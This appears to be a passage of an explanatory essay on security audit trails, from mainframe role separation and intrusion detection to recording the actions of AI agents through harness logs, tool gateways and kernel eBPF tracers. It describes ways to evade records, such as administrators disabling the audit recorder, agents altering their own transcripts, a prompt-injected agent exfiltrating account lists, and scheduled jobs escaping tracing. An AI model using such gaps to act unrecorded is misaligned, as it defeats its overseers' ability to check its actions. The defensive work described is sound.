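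SELinux applies its label checks even to root processes. Its multilevel policy, meant for systems that hold classified data, has three administrative roles, one for running the machine (sysadm_r), one for managing the SELinux policy (secadm_r), and one for managing the audit rules and log (auditadm_r). Anyone who can change the policy can give themselves access to the log, so the first two roles have to be separate. Red Hat's version gives sysadm_r the powers of secadm_r by default, and a site must disable a policy module to separate them. Most machines that run SELinux use a simpler policy, under which administrators normally work unconfined and can change the audit rules and log.

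Solaris 11 uses rights profiles, which are sets of permitted operations that a site can assign to a person or role. Audit Configuration covers the settings, Audit Control covers starting and stopping the service, and Audit Review covers reading the trail. Starting and stopping are in the same profile, so these profiles do not provide the two-person control suggested in 1987. By default, root is a role that people assume after logging in under their own names, so the audit user ID still identifies them. But root has all the audit powers, so the separation works only if the site limits who can assume that role.

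### Administrators who control the machine itself

All four arrangements depend on software that an administrator with enough privileges can change. On z/OS, programs in certain libraries can run with the authority of the operating system. *z/OS Top Ten Critical Assessment Findings* (Marshall, 2015), a presentation for the mainframe security company Vanguard Integrity Professionals, warns that anyone who can update such a library can create a program that bypasses security controls. That person needs neither SPECIAL nor AUDITOR. Unix systems have a similar weakness in kernel modules, code that an administrator can add to the running kernel.

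| Separation | Attack through privileged code | Attack through the startup configuration |
|---|---|---|
| RACF attributes | A program in an authorised library can bypass RACF | SMF's settings can exclude type 80 records |
| Linux capabilities | A module can disable the recorder | The option `audit=0` keeps auditing off until the next restart |
| SELinux roles | A module can bypass the role checks | On many systems, `selinux=0` starts Linux without SELinux |
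| Solaris roles | A module can disable the recorder | Starting from another disk can expose the audit files |

The administrator of a virtual machine's host can tamper with the audit trail more simply, by stopping the virtual machine, editing its disk from outside and restarting it, or by replacing it with a copy made before the incriminating event. The audit system inside the virtual machine cannot record either action. Locking the Linux audit rules until reboot doesn't help against someone who can choose what the machine boots.

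Signed kernel modules, verified startup and disk encryption make these attacks harder if someone other than the administrator holds the keys and controls the settings that enforce them. The administrator also cannot alter or delete records already sent to a machine that someone else runs. Without such measures, separate roles mainly deter casual abuse and force a determined administrator to do something conspicuous, such as restarting the machine.

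### How often separation fails

IBM slides, Nelson (2016), in *RACF Utilities for Auditors (and Friends!)*, include the figure that 47 per cent of mainframe environments gave people excessive access to the SMF data sets. Nelson credits the figure to Vanguard but does not give a sample size or date. Vanguard's own presentations supply some of the background:

| Source | Excessive access to SMF data sets | Sample |
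|---|---|---|
| Vanguard Integrity Professionals (2012) | Not in the top ten findings | Not stated with the figures |
| Marshall (2015) | 44% | Over 200 environments in eight years |
| Nelson (2016) | 47% | Not stated |
| Nelson (2024), in *Zero Trust and RACF* | Seventh in the top ten, with no percentage | Not stated |

The data came from Vanguard's security assessments of its clients. *"Top Ten" Critical Assessment Findings in IBM z/OS (RACF) Environment* (Emrich, 2014) lists private companies and federal, state and local agencies among them. The abstract for that talk, *Top Ten Critical Assesment Findings in z/OS Environments* (2014), mentions over 150 environments in five years. Vanguard used an eight-year period in 2015, so the figures do not show a reliable trend.

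The 47 per cent figure is evidence that excessive access is common, but not that administrators could rewrite the trail at nearly half of all mainframe sites. Vanguard's clients are not a random sample, and the company sells software and services to fix the problems it finds. "Excessive access" can also include read access. Marshall explains that read access could help someone find weaknesses to exploit, but only update access or higher would let them corrupt the log. None of the presentations reports the two separately.

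Nelson's slides also report excessive access to the authorised libraries in 46 per cent of environments. Vanguard rated this "severe" and the SMF finding only "high", which makes sense because someone who can change those libraries may be able to get round RACF entirely. Marshall's remedy for the SMF problem is to allow access only to systems programmers and the jobs that process the records, and to log every update. But systems programmers often maintain the operating system too, so even a site that follows this advice may leave its audit trail under the control of people whose actions it is supposed to record.

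These figures do not show how often one person holds both SPECIAL and AUDITOR, and there seem to be no comparable public figures for Linux or Solaris. IBM advises sites not to give SPECIAL users the AUDITOR attribute, but some official and commercial instructions permit or require the combination. The US defence rule on AUDITOR, as reproduced by STIG Viewer (2026), accepts auditing or security staff, with a written justification, so it does not clearly rule out a security administrator. SailPoint's *Set Logging Options*, part of the setup instructions for a product that manages user accounts, requires the installer's ID to have both attributes.

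There are some signs of improvement. Planet Mainframe's *z/OS Security Assessments* (2025) reports that consultants at the security firm Vertali now see some of Vanguard's 2015 findings less often, though the article does not identify which ones. NetSPI, a security testing company, found in *Mainframe State of the Platform* (2025) that most organisations send SMF records to a separate monitoring system. If the mainframe's administrators do not control that system, excessive access to the original data sets does less harm.

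### The cost for a small team

A company may have two mainframe administrators who cover for each other at night and on holiday. If one has only SPECIAL and the other only AUDITOR, neither can do the other's job in an emergency, but giving both attributes to both administrators removes the separation. An emergency ID with a sealed password is a possible compromise, as long as someone else reviews each use. IBM's *Administration control*, a checklist for auditors, includes questions about whether a site has such an ID with SPECIAL and how it protects the password.

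Two-person control of the audit switch is even harder. If one authorised person turns auditing off for maintenance and the other is ill, the machine either runs unrecorded until the other returns or stays out of service. The rule therefore suits sites that always have a second authorised person available.

For most small teams, hiring an outside auditor is probably better value than splitting administration and auditing between two close colleagues. The auditor could have ROAUDIT and receive copies of a few kinds of record, such as SETROPTS commands and new grants of AUDITOR, on a machine the administrators do not run. These events should be rare, so checking them need not take long. But the auditor must know enough to question a plausible explanation, and the company has to pay for that expertise even if it needs only an hour of it a month.

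## Choosing what to record and reading the result

An outside auditor can check a few kinds of rare event in an hour a month, but nobody could read a full trail of system calls. A site therefore has to decide what to record, what to keep, and which records a person or program will examine.

### The size of a full trail

Suppose a busy server records 20,000 events a second. In the simulated mail-server test, auditd's records averaged 850 bytes, while Zhao and colleagues report an average of 24 for Nitro's compact encoding. Multiplying the rate by the record size and the 86,400 seconds in a day gives these volumes:

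| | auditd | Compact encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Average record | 850 bytes | 24 bytes |
| Volume per day | 1.5 terabytes | 41 gigabytes |
| Time to fill 10 terabytes | About 7 days | About 8 months |
| Records per day | 1.7 billion | 1.7 billion |

In a three-minute run of the same mail-server benchmark, Sekar and colleagues collected 26 gigabytes from auditd and 9 gigabytes from Sysdig. They calculated that even a tenth of the Sysdig rate would produce over 400 gigabytes per machine per day, though this figure is extrapolated from a stress test. They put the range for existing systems at several gigabytes to hundreds of gigabytes a day.

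Retention matters because some intruders stay hidden for months. A site with 10 terabytes of storage and auditd's record size would delete the evidence of a break-in after a week. Compact encoding largely solves this problem, but it doesn't reduce the number of records. Someone who read one record a second for eight hours a day would need 60,000 days to read one day's trail.

### Selecting before or after recording

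An administrator can choose in advance which events the system will record, which is called pre-selection, or the system can record everything it can and leave an investigator to search for the relevant events later, which is called post-selection. Linux audit supports both. Its rules control which events it records, and its tools, according to SUSE, filter the stored trail by user, file, system call or outcome.

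The National Computer Security Center considered better performance the main advantage of pre-selection. But nobody can reliably predict which events will matter. Suppose a site records only failed attempts to open the salary file, and a newspaper later publishes the salaries. If the person who leaked them had permission to read the file, the trail won't show that they opened it. The site also can't tell how many relevant events it failed to record.

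Post-selection lets the investigator ask that question after the leak. However, the system must write and store every record, and a heavily loaded recorder may lose some. The Center required that trusted software answer queries, expand compressed records and output the results. If that software omitted a record, the investigator could reach the wrong conclusion even though the stored trail was complete.

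A site that records everything must also choose what to keep, because limited storage forces it to delete old records. A sensible compromise is to keep records of logins, administrative actions and openings of sensitive files for a long time, and records of the much more numerous reads and writes for a shorter period. The site would still be unable to answer some questions, but it would know which kinds of record it had deleted and from what date.

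### Anderson's search for abnormal use

James Anderson, whose 1972 study recommended the reference monitor, later studied how to find misuse in a large audit trail. His company's *Computer Security Threat Monitoring and Surveillance* (1980) was written for a customer that collected SMF records from its mainframes every day. The resulting audit reports went mostly to data-processing staff and usually did not reach the people responsible for the data. Anderson wrote that audit trails in general were "rarely complete and almost never geared to the needs of the security officers".

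Anderson distinguished outsiders, who have no right to use the computer, from three kinds of internal user:

- A masquerader uses someone else's account. This adds to the owner's normal activity, so it may show up as logins at odd hours, unusual amounts of data or unfamiliar files.
- A legitimate user misuses access they already have. Large thefts may stand out, but Anderson did not expect any statistical method to catch someone who extracted two extra records.
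- A clandestine user has or can seize control of the machine's most privileged state, and can work below the level at which the system makes audit records or suppress them.

Anderson conceded that a clandestine user who seizes control in this way "is not capable of being audited". As countermeasures, Anderson proposed comparing the operating system's code with a reference copy and giving each major component its own audit trail, so that an intruder would have to suppress records in several places. Measuring processor and storage use might also reveal hidden activity, but Anderson thought this very unlikely to work.

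For the other users, Anderson proposed building a profile of normal behaviour. A program would group each user's sessions by the exact set of files they used, then track measures such as processor time, session length and the amount of data transferred. For each measure, it needed only the number of sessions n, the sum S of the values and the sum Q of their squares. From these it could calculate the mean m and standard deviation s without keeping the old audit records:

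m = S / n

s = √(Q / n − m²)

The program reported any value more than 2.58 standard deviations from the mean. Suppose rortiz's sessions with a particular set of files transfer an average of 200 records, with a standard deviation of 30. The upper limit is 200 + 2.58 × 30, or about 277. A session that transfers 5,000 records would trigger a report, but one that transfers 202 would not. If rortiz opened the salary file for the first time, the program would report a new set of files, even if the amount of data was normal.

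Anderson also compared the times at which people logged in. If Aᵢ and Bᵢ are the numbers of logins in hour i on two different days, the score is:

score = Σ (Aᵢ − Bᵢ)²

Three users with regular habits scored 0, 8 and 11, while two others scored 41 and 107. A high score could mean that someone else was using the account or that its owner kept irregular hours. The measure was useless for users who normally worked at any hour of any day.

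The statistical limits would also produce many false alarms. For normally distributed data, about 1 per cent of values fall more than 2.58 standard deviations from the mean, although Anderson put such values in the "five percent range". Even at 1 per cent, a site that ran five tests on each of 2,000 ordinary sessions a day would get about 100 daily exceptions. Anderson expected nearly all exceptions to be harmless and suggested investigating people whose abnormal results recurred. To limit the work, a security officer could monitor a list of 50 to 100 users at a time.

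### Denning's model and the first tools

Denning's *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1986) developed a similar approach into a general design for detecting misuse as it happened. Its hypothesis was that exploiting a system's flaws involves abnormal use of the system, which should show up in the audit records. The design did not depend on a particular operating system or on knowledge of its flaws.

Each record in the model has six fields: the subject, the action, the object, any error, the resources used and the time. A complex command becomes several records, each with one object. In Denning's example, a user called Smith tries to copy a game into a library directory without permission to write there:

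| Subject | Action | Object | Error | Resources used | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | Execute | The copy program | None | Processor time: 2 units | 11058521678 |
| Smith | Read | Smith's copy of the game | None | Records: 0 | 11058521679 |
| Smith | Write | The library's copy | Write violation | Records: 0 | 11058521680 |

This layout makes it easy to count how often Smith violates permissions or to notice that Smith has reached an unfamiliar file. Denning proposed five ways to decide whether such a measurement was abnormal:

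| Model | When a measurement is abnormal |
|---|---|
| Operational | It passes a fixed limit, such as ten failed passwords in a short time |
| Mean and standard deviation | It is too far from the average of earlier values |
| Multivariate | The combination of two or more measures is unusual |
| Markov process | An event is unlikely to follow the one before it, as in a strange sequence of commands |
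| Time series | The value is unlikely at that time, given the order and spacing of earlier values |

The operational model works like the alarm that the Orange Book requires at B3. The second model resembles Anderson's test, but Denning did not assume that the data followed a normal distribution. By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance that a value lies more than d standard deviations from the mean is at most 1/d², whatever the distribution. This limit is 6.25 per cent for d = 4 and 15 per cent for Anderson's 2.58, so his test could produce far more false alarms than the normal distribution suggests.

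Existing audit records did not fit the model well. Most SMF records had no field for the user, so software had to work it out from other records of the same job. The Unix version Denning examined recorded commands but not file access. Timing involved a trade-off, since a record made at the start of an action allows a quick response, while one made at the end can include the outcome and the resources used. Denning suggested recording access to sensitive data at both points, but warned that too much auditing could slow the system or overload the detector.

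SRI International, the research institute where Denning worked, built the model into a system called IDES (Lunt, Jagannathan and colleagues, *IDES*, 1988). Smaha's *Haystack* (1988) presented a tool that reduced the audit trails of US Air Force computers to short summaries for a security officer. *Summary of the Trusted Information Systems (TIS) Report on Intrusion Detection Systems* (1991) describes the IDES model as the basis of most research in the field up to then, including Haystack.

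Lunt (1988) surveyed this early work in *Automated Audit Trail Analysis and Intrusion Detection* and explained why it was needed. Closing every security hole was not feasible, and no technology could stop legitimate users from abusing their authority. People therefore regarded auditing as "the last line of defense", but they needed software to find suspicious behaviour in the large volume of audit data.

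### Removing records without losing answers

Record reduction discards stored or incoming records that seem to add nothing to an investigation. Many methods try to preserve the evidence of what caused what. If a process reads the salary file twice and nothing has changed the file in between, the second read doesn't create a new route for information to spread. An investigator tracing how information spread between processes and files doesn't need the record of that read.

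Zhao and colleagues built this kind of filter into Nitro-R, a variant of Nitro. It treats a record as a duplicate if the system call, process number and arguments match those of an earlier record from the past second. Nitro-R removes duplicates before it signs the records, so the missing ones do not invalidate the cryptographic tags. It can also adjust the time window, using the times t₀ and t₁ of the previous and current occurrences:

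window = min(1, 2(t₁ − t₀) + 0.001) seconds

An event that recurs after a tenth of a second would get a window of 0.201 seconds. The tests used a fixed window of one second.

Nitro-R reduced redundant records by 88 per cent in the stress tests and 50 per cent in the tests with everyday programs. Zhao and colleagues report that it cut runtime overhead by an average of 34 per cent compared with Nitro. However, their detailed results show average cuts of 24 per cent in the stress tests and 11 per cent in the everyday ones, so 34 per cent is probably too high as a general estimate.

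What matters more is whether the reduced trail can answer questions that come up later. Suppose a process reads the salary file 100 times within one second, 4,096 bytes at a time and with the same arguments. A filter that compares only the fields above would keep one record:

| Later question | What the reduced trail shows |
|---|---|
| Did the process read the file? | Yes |
| How much did it read? | 4,096 bytes, although the true total was 409,600 |
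| Did it read the file after mchen changed it halfway through that second? | Nothing certain, because the surviving record comes from before the change |
| Did it then read another file under the same descriptor number? | The opening of that file, but possibly not the read |

The last two cases show that a time limit does not guarantee a correct account of cause and effect. A safer filter would keep the second read if the file or the meaning of its descriptor had changed. Storing the number of repeats and the time of the last one would also preserve more information with little overhead.

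Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that filtering may make the timing less precise, but cite earlier research that found little harm to investigations. They still recommend Nitro over Nitro-R for financial systems, government and critical infrastructure. This is sensible because these organisations may need to establish exactly when an event happened or how much data someone took.

A site could test a filter on simulated attacks before adopting it, using the method in *APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026). They reconstructed 56 attacks from published reports, hid them among ordinary activity, and specified which combinations of records would prove each of the attacker's actions. For example, one record might show that process 4127 created a file, while another identifies the program that process was running. With the full set of logs, 70.1 per cent of the provable actions needed at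 least two records, so discarding one apparently minor record could make an action impossible to prove. But 63.4 per cent had more than one sufficient combination, so a filter could remove some records and still leave those actions provable.

This method tests a filter only against the questions the test's designers thought to ask. A filter that passes may still remove data that an unforeseen investigation needs. Pre-selection carries the same risk.

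### How often people read the trail

The National Computer Security Center recommended reviewing audit trails weekly, but warned that even this might not be frequent enough. There seems to be no reliable data on how many organisations review their trails weekly. RSH Consulting's 2018 survey found that many mainframe sites extract security records every working day, but a site can extract records without anyone examining them.

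The available evidence is indirect. In the early 1990s, Lunt wrote in *Detecting Intruders in Computer Systems* that most systems that collected audit data could not analyse it automatically. The alternative was to read it by hand, which Martinez called "difficult and usually ineffective" in *VMS MAP 1.0* when presenting an analysis tool for the US Department of Energy.

Today, software can search records continuously and send people alerts. Yet *SIR-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for automated investigators, assumes that analysts can thoroughly investigate only a fraction of the alerts from cloud systems. A site may therefore nominally follow the weekly advice and still leave most alerts unexplored. These sources come from people building or testing analysis tools, who had reason to emphasise the problem. The sources suggest that thorough human review is uncommon, but they do not show how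 often an organisation ignores its trail completely.

### Language models as investigators

Language models can now query logs, follow leads and write a report, which may allow sites to investigate more alerts. *LEGION* (Amouyal, Glick and colleagues, 2026) tested five ways of organising a language-model investigator on two simulated companies. The investigator received a short alert, such as a warning about a suspicious email, and had to search hundreds of thousands of events for the addresses and other details connected with the attack.

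Recall, the share of genuine indicators that the investigator found, ranged from 0.82 to 0.88. Precision, the share of reported indicators that were genuine, ranged from 0.61 to 0.72. If an attack left 20 indicators, an investigator with a recall of 0.85 and a precision of 0.68 would report 25, 17 of them genuine and 8 false, and would miss 3.

The simulation deliberately included harmless late-night sessions, logins by travelling employees, bulk file operations and clusters of failed logins. Several of these are the kind of abnormal use that Anderson wanted to report. The investigators coped fairly well with the volume of events but had more trouble distinguishing an attack from unusual but innocent work. In one set of tests, tripling the total number of events reduced precision only from 0.69 to 0.65.

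Wang and colleagues set a stricter standard by checking whether the records an investigator found were enough to prove each action. Across eleven models, the investigators retrieved enough evidence for an average of 44.3 per cent of the provable actions, but cited enough of it in their reports for a reader to confirm only 25 per cent.

The results were also unstable. When Wang and colleagues removed the network logs, the share of provable actions with sufficient citations fell by only 1.6 percentage points. But 35.5 per cent of the actions that the investigators had supported no longer had sufficient citations, although the remaining logs still contained the proof. Newly supported actions offset most of these losses. Some of the change may be ordinary variation, because the comparison used separate runs.

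*CyberClear* (Chen, Huo and colleagues, 2026) gave investigators no initial alert and asked them to reconstruct attacks from the logs alone. Scores fell as the average number of log files grew from about 3 in the easiest cases to 83 in the hardest. In one case, the audit log showed that a Python program had started the shell bash, which ran the command stty. One system wrongly reported that Python had run stty directly. In a real investigation, a mistake like this could lead people to attribute an action to the wrong program even though the trail was accurate.

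Chen and colleagues improved the results by having their system reproduce suspected attack steps in an isolated environment and compare the outcome with the logs, but their best score for the order and causes of events was only 0.65 out of 1. Another language model assigned the scores, so small differences between systems may not be meaningful.

These tests used simulated or reconstructed attacks, and newer models may do better. For now, the results support using language models to find leads that a person then checks against the original records, but they do not justify treating a report with no findings as proof that no attack occurred.

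Volume is a problem for these tools too. *Know the Normal, Track the Attack* (2026) describes ANCHOR, a system that filters kernel audit records for suspicious interactions before a language model examines them. The model cannot investigate any part of an attack that the filter discards, but a site that has kept the full trail can run a better filter later.

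## Applying the same design to the actions of AI agents

Language models can search audit trails and also take the actions recorded in them. An AI agent is a system in which an AI model acts by calling tools, such as a command line, a file editor or a web service. The model outputs a tool's name and arguments. A program called the harness runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which then makes its next call. The harness usually also logs the run.

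### The agent's own account

A harness's log has the same weakness as the payroll program's log, because the software that acts also writes the record. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares agents with operating systems and points out that a kernel writes the audit trail for the programs it runs, whereas an agent's transcript goes into files that the agent's own tools can modify.

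In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the harness. They also tested whether a hash chain, in which each entry contains a hash of the one before, would help. They made one harness write false records in 28 runs, leaving out a reply from the model in half and inventing a sentence in the other half. The chain passed its check every time, because nobody had changed the entries after the harness wrote them.

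Records also had unplanned gaps. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, refused some of the model's replies, such as those with several tool calls, and recorded neither the reply nor the refusal. This happened in 19 of 28 runs with one company's model. The refused calls never ran, so the logs omitted requests but not effects, though a reader could not tell that anything was missing.

Some products add protection to this kind of log. *Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026) describes an open-source recorder of about 5,300 lines that runs inside the agent and hash-chains its entries. An outside witness can periodically store the number of entries and the latest hash, which exposes later deletions but not actions that the recorder never logged. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Yue Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also proves this limit for a simple model of an audit. If an agent could have taken a forbidden action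 without changing any independent record, no check of its own signed log can establish that it didn't.

The summary an agent writes for its user contains even less. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied 5,851 coding sessions and found that the final report referred to about one action in eleven. A summary is supposed to leave things out, so this is not evidence of deception. But the share was no higher in sessions that a person later had to correct, so a developer can't count on a fuller report when something has gone wrong.

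A second, independent record makes alterations much easier to detect. Dai and colleagues kept a ledger outside the harness that recorded what passed between the harness and the model, then compared it with the harness's own record. On runs with a model they had not used when writing their rules, the comparison flagged 64 of 66 altered records and none of 84 unaltered ones.

### The tool gateway as a reference monitor

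A tool gateway is a service that forwards each call from an agent to its tools and can record it. Many gateways use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard format for connecting agents to tools. The gateway is a natural place for the recorder for the same reason the kernel is, and Anderson's three requirements for a reference monitor are a good test of it.

Whether every call passes through the gateway depends on how the site sets up the agent. The MCP gateway in *Causality Laundering* (2026) intercepts every call only if it is the sole route between the agent and the tool server. Many agents have other routes. Elastic's guide to auditing a coding agent lists separate events for shell commands, MCP calls, file edits and the start of sub-agents, so a gateway for MCP calls alone would record only one of the four.

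The operating system can close much of this gap. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) describes two ways: intercepting connections in the kernel, or setting network rules so that the tools' processes can reach only the gateway. Either is better than relying on developers to route each call correctly. However, whether every call passes through the gateway then depends on the kernel, and network rules do not route a script's changes to local files through the gateway.

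The second requirement is that the agent cannot alter the gateway, its records or its settings. These are the three protection rules of the 1987 audit guide, applied to the gateway. The gateway needs its own account, or preferably its own machine. Running it as a separate process under the agent's account is not enough, because an agent with a shell can normally change any file that account can change. As with any audit trail, someone other than the gateway's administrator should review the records.

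The third requirement, that the mechanism be small enough to verify, is the one a gateway is most likely to meet, because code that copies a call to a log and passes it on can be short. A gateway is much harder to verify if it uses a language model to summarise calls or decide which ones to keep, and Li and colleagues give defences that depend on a model's judgement only partial credit on this requirement. The kernel and any network rules that force calls through the gateway also belong to the trusted computing base, which can still be large when the gateway is small.

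A gateway can also record requests that never take effect. Docker, which sells such a product, says that only the component enforcing a policy can record that it denied a call or held it for human approval. This is correct for refused tool calls, since the kernel has nothing to record if the tool never starts.

The gateway must record enough about each call for an investigator to reconstruct it. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) lists the tool, the definition of its inputs, the argument values, the result and the later steps that used the result. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of a log that shows a database query but omits its text and the data returned. Such a log covers the action, but not in enough detail to reconstruct it.

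Legal rules may leave this choice to the operator. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow the automatic recording of events, but Yue Zhao and colleagues note that it does not specify which records would settle a particular question. Article 12 and the Orange Book's C2 text both require a capability, though C2 also lists the fields each record must contain.

### One script in two records

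Suppose the payroll clerk mchen, who is allowed to read the salary file, asks an agent to send the March report to the company's accountant. The agent has a shell, and it runs a script that sends a file. The gateway requires a stated purpose with each call. The table shows what the gateway and the kernel could record, with invented values:

| | Tool gateway | Kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Session 81, opened by mchen | mchen's user ID; process 6021, a child of the agent's process |
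| Purpose | "Send the March report to the accountant" | Nothing |
| Command | `bash send_report.sh` | `bash` starts and runs `curl`, a program that transfers data |
| Files | Nothing beyond the script's name | `send_report.sh` and `/payroll/salaries`, both opened for reading |
| Network | Nothing | A connection to 203.0.113.20 and 18,432 bytes written to it |
| Result | Exit status 0 and the output "Sent" | Both processes end with status 0 |

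An investigator with only the gateway's record would probably conclude that the agent had done what mchen asked. The gateway recorded the command accurately, but what the script did depended on its contents. If the agent had created the script through a file tool behind the same gateway, an earlier record might contain its text. If the script was already on the machine, the investigator would need a copy of the version that ran.

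The stated purpose is also weaker evidence than the rest of the gateway's record. The model wrote it, so the gateway can confirm only that the agent sent those words with the call.

The kernel's record shows that the script opened the salary file and connected to an outside address, but not that mchen had asked for something else. Without that information, the transfer could be a routine payroll job.

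An investigator who reads both records has good reason to examine the script, because the files it opened do not fit the stated purpose. As in the earlier case of mchen and the holiday calendar, the records still don't prove that the script sent the salary data. The gateway should store the process number of each shell it starts, because matching the records by time alone becomes unreliable when several agents run commands at once.

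### Recording agents from the kernel

Researchers have built eBPF tools that combine parts of these two views without a gateway. AgentSight, described by Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, collects two streams of data:

1. It attaches to the functions that encrypt and decrypt network traffic in libraries such as OpenSSL, and copies the agent's exchanges with the model while they are readable.
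2. It records events in the kernel, such as starting programs, opening files and making connections, for the agent's process and its descendants.

A program outside the kernel then links the model's replies to the events that followed. It uses the tree of parent and child processes, a time window of 100 to 500 milliseconds, and text that appears in both a reply and the arguments of later system calls. For example, if a reply contains a file name and a child process soon opens that file, AgentSight connects the two. A second language model checks the combined trace for suspicious behaviour.

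In one test, Zheng and colleagues asked an agent to build a program. Hidden instructions on a web page led the agent to send the machine's list of user accounts to a server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, covering the sequence from the web page to the transfer. The test resembles the example of mchen's script and shows that one tool can collect both halves of the evidence. But it is a single case, and Zheng and colleagues do not report how often AgentSight links an event to the wrong reply.

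AgentSight's links also depend on events happening soon after the reply, in processes that descend from the agent. If the agent creates a scheduled job that runs after the agent has exited, the job meets neither condition. The system's scheduler starts the job, so it does not descend from the agent, and no reply from the model falls within the time window.

*AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) labels the processes and files involved in each interaction between an agent and its model. When the agent sends the model a new prompt, an eBPF program assigns the interaction a number, which child processes inherit. If one of them writes a file, AgentLoupe associates the number with the file's inode, and a process that later opens the file receives the number too. In a test with a delayed scheduled job, AgentLoupe traced the job and its network connection back to the original request.

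Labels can spread too far because one widely read file could pass its number to many unrelated processes. AgentLoupe limits this by assigning a new number to each independent prompt and recording a link to the old one. Bao and colleagues have not yet measured how often labels are wrong or missing, so an investigator should treat them as leads.

The table shows how much each tool slowed the coding agent Claude Code on three similar tasks. Bao and colleagues measured both AgentSight and AgentLoupe on one machine, so only the last two columns are directly comparable:

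| Task | AgentSight, Zheng and colleagues | AgentSight, Bao and colleagues | AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examining a code repository | 3.4% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| Compiling code | 0.4% | 1.7% | 7.7% |

These overheads are small for most sites, but the estimates are rough because Zheng and colleagues ran each task only three times and Bao and colleagues only five, and the time an agent waits for its model varies from run to run.

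*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses similar labels but records only processes and files. The paper compares it with Langfuse, which collects traces from inside an application. In the same run, Langfuse recorded the prompts and model calls but not the later actions of a separate script that read a file the agent had produced. Agent-Warden recorded the script's actions but no prompts. It reconstructed the expected chain of events in all 30 runs of each version on each of two types of processor, and slowed a demanding synthetic workload by 0.2 to 3.5 per cent.

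The 30 successful runs all repeated one prepared scenario, so they are evidence that the tool is consistent, but not that it would work equally well elsewhere. Agent-Warden does not cover io_uring, mapped files or network connections. In mchen's case, it would show the script reading the salary file but not the transfer. It can also lose a file's label when the kernel removes the inode from memory or the machine restarts.

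All of these tools need a trustworthy kernel, so an agent with root privileges undermines them as it would any other eBPF collector. Tools that copy model traffic also create a confidentiality problem, because their records may contain every document the agent sent to the model. Those records need as much protection as the most sensitive of those documents.

### A Kubernetes trail that could not explain a change

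A system that records actions at the right place must also record enough about them. Kubo's *We Couldn't Reconstruct What an AI Agent Did to Our Kubernetes API* (November 2026) describes a company that ran an AI agent on its Kubernetes cluster. Staff saw signs that the agent had done something to the cluster. To find out whether it had changed the configuration, they checked the audit log of the API server, which handles requests to view or change the cluster.

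The log showed only that a certain service account, an identity for software instead of a person, had called the API at a certain time. The Kubo team found two causes. One was the audit policy, which has four levels:

| Level | What Kubernetes records |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing |
| Metadata | The user, time, resource and type of operation |
| Request | The same, plus the content of the request |
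| RequestResponse | The same, plus the content of the reply |

The cluster recorded metadata only, which Kubo describes as common because it saves storage. At that level, the log can show that an agent updated a container's settings but not which setting it changed or to what value. The other cause was that several agent tasks shared a service account or reused the same login token, so the log recorded them all under the same name.

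The API server recorded what its settings required, and the team could have prevented both problems with a fuller audit level and a separate account for each agent. These changes have to come before an incident, because no later setting can add a missing identity or request to an old record. Even with them, the team would have needed records of the exchanges between the agent and its model to learn what the agent was trying to accomplish.

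The API log also doesn't cover commands that run inside a container without calling the API. *Auditing user activity in pods and nodes with the Security Profiles Operator* (2025), from CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, describes an add-on that fills part of this gap. The add-on uses the kernel to log new processes in containers and on their host machines, and the article presents it as a companion to the API log.

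### Where the precedent fails

The Orange Book required systems to identify users individually as well as audit their actions, but many agents are not individually identified. Li and colleagues observe that an agent has no identity of its own and acts with the full authority of the person who runs it. If an agent runs under mchen's account, the kernel records the same user ID and login user ID for the agent's actions as for mchen's own.

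Yue Zhao and colleagues work through an invented case of this kind. A mail gateway records four emails with attachments sent from an agent's account, but the agent's signed log contains only three. The agent may have sent the fourth without logging it, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have sent the email from the same account. The records cannot show which of these happened, because the account does not identify the sender. Sites can remove this ambiguity with existing technology by giving each agent its own credentials.

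Delegated actions are harder to trace because an agent can give part of its task to a sub-agent, which may pass work to another. If each agent runs as a separate process on one machine, the kernel's records of parent and child processes preserve the chain of delegation. But several sub-agents may run inside one process, where the kernel cannot distinguish them, or on machines that belong to different companies. The login user ID solved a similar problem for people who switch accounts, but it does not carry over from one machine to another. Agents would need to pass an equivalent identifier with each task, and every recorder would have to store it.

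*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes whoever operates the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates the agents, responsible for keeping such trails coherent. This rule is workable within one company, but when two companies' agents deal with each other directly, there may be no single operator to take responsibility.

Kernel auditing is weakest when an agent acts on a remote service. If an agent tells a cloud provider to delete a customer database, the local kernel records only an encrypted connection and a few hundred bytes, while the deletion happens on the provider's machines. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) therefore moves the checkpoint to the cloud service's interface. The agent holds no credentials for making changes there, and the service accepts changes only from a broker, which can record each one.

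This restores a point that every change must pass through, but only for services that the customer can configure to refuse all other credentials. For other services, the provider's log may be the only independent record of an action's effect, and the provider decides which fields it contains, how long to keep it and whether customers can read it. An Orange Book evaluator could examine a machine's whole trusted computing base, but a company whose agents use twenty outside services would depend on twenty logging systems that it cannot inspect.
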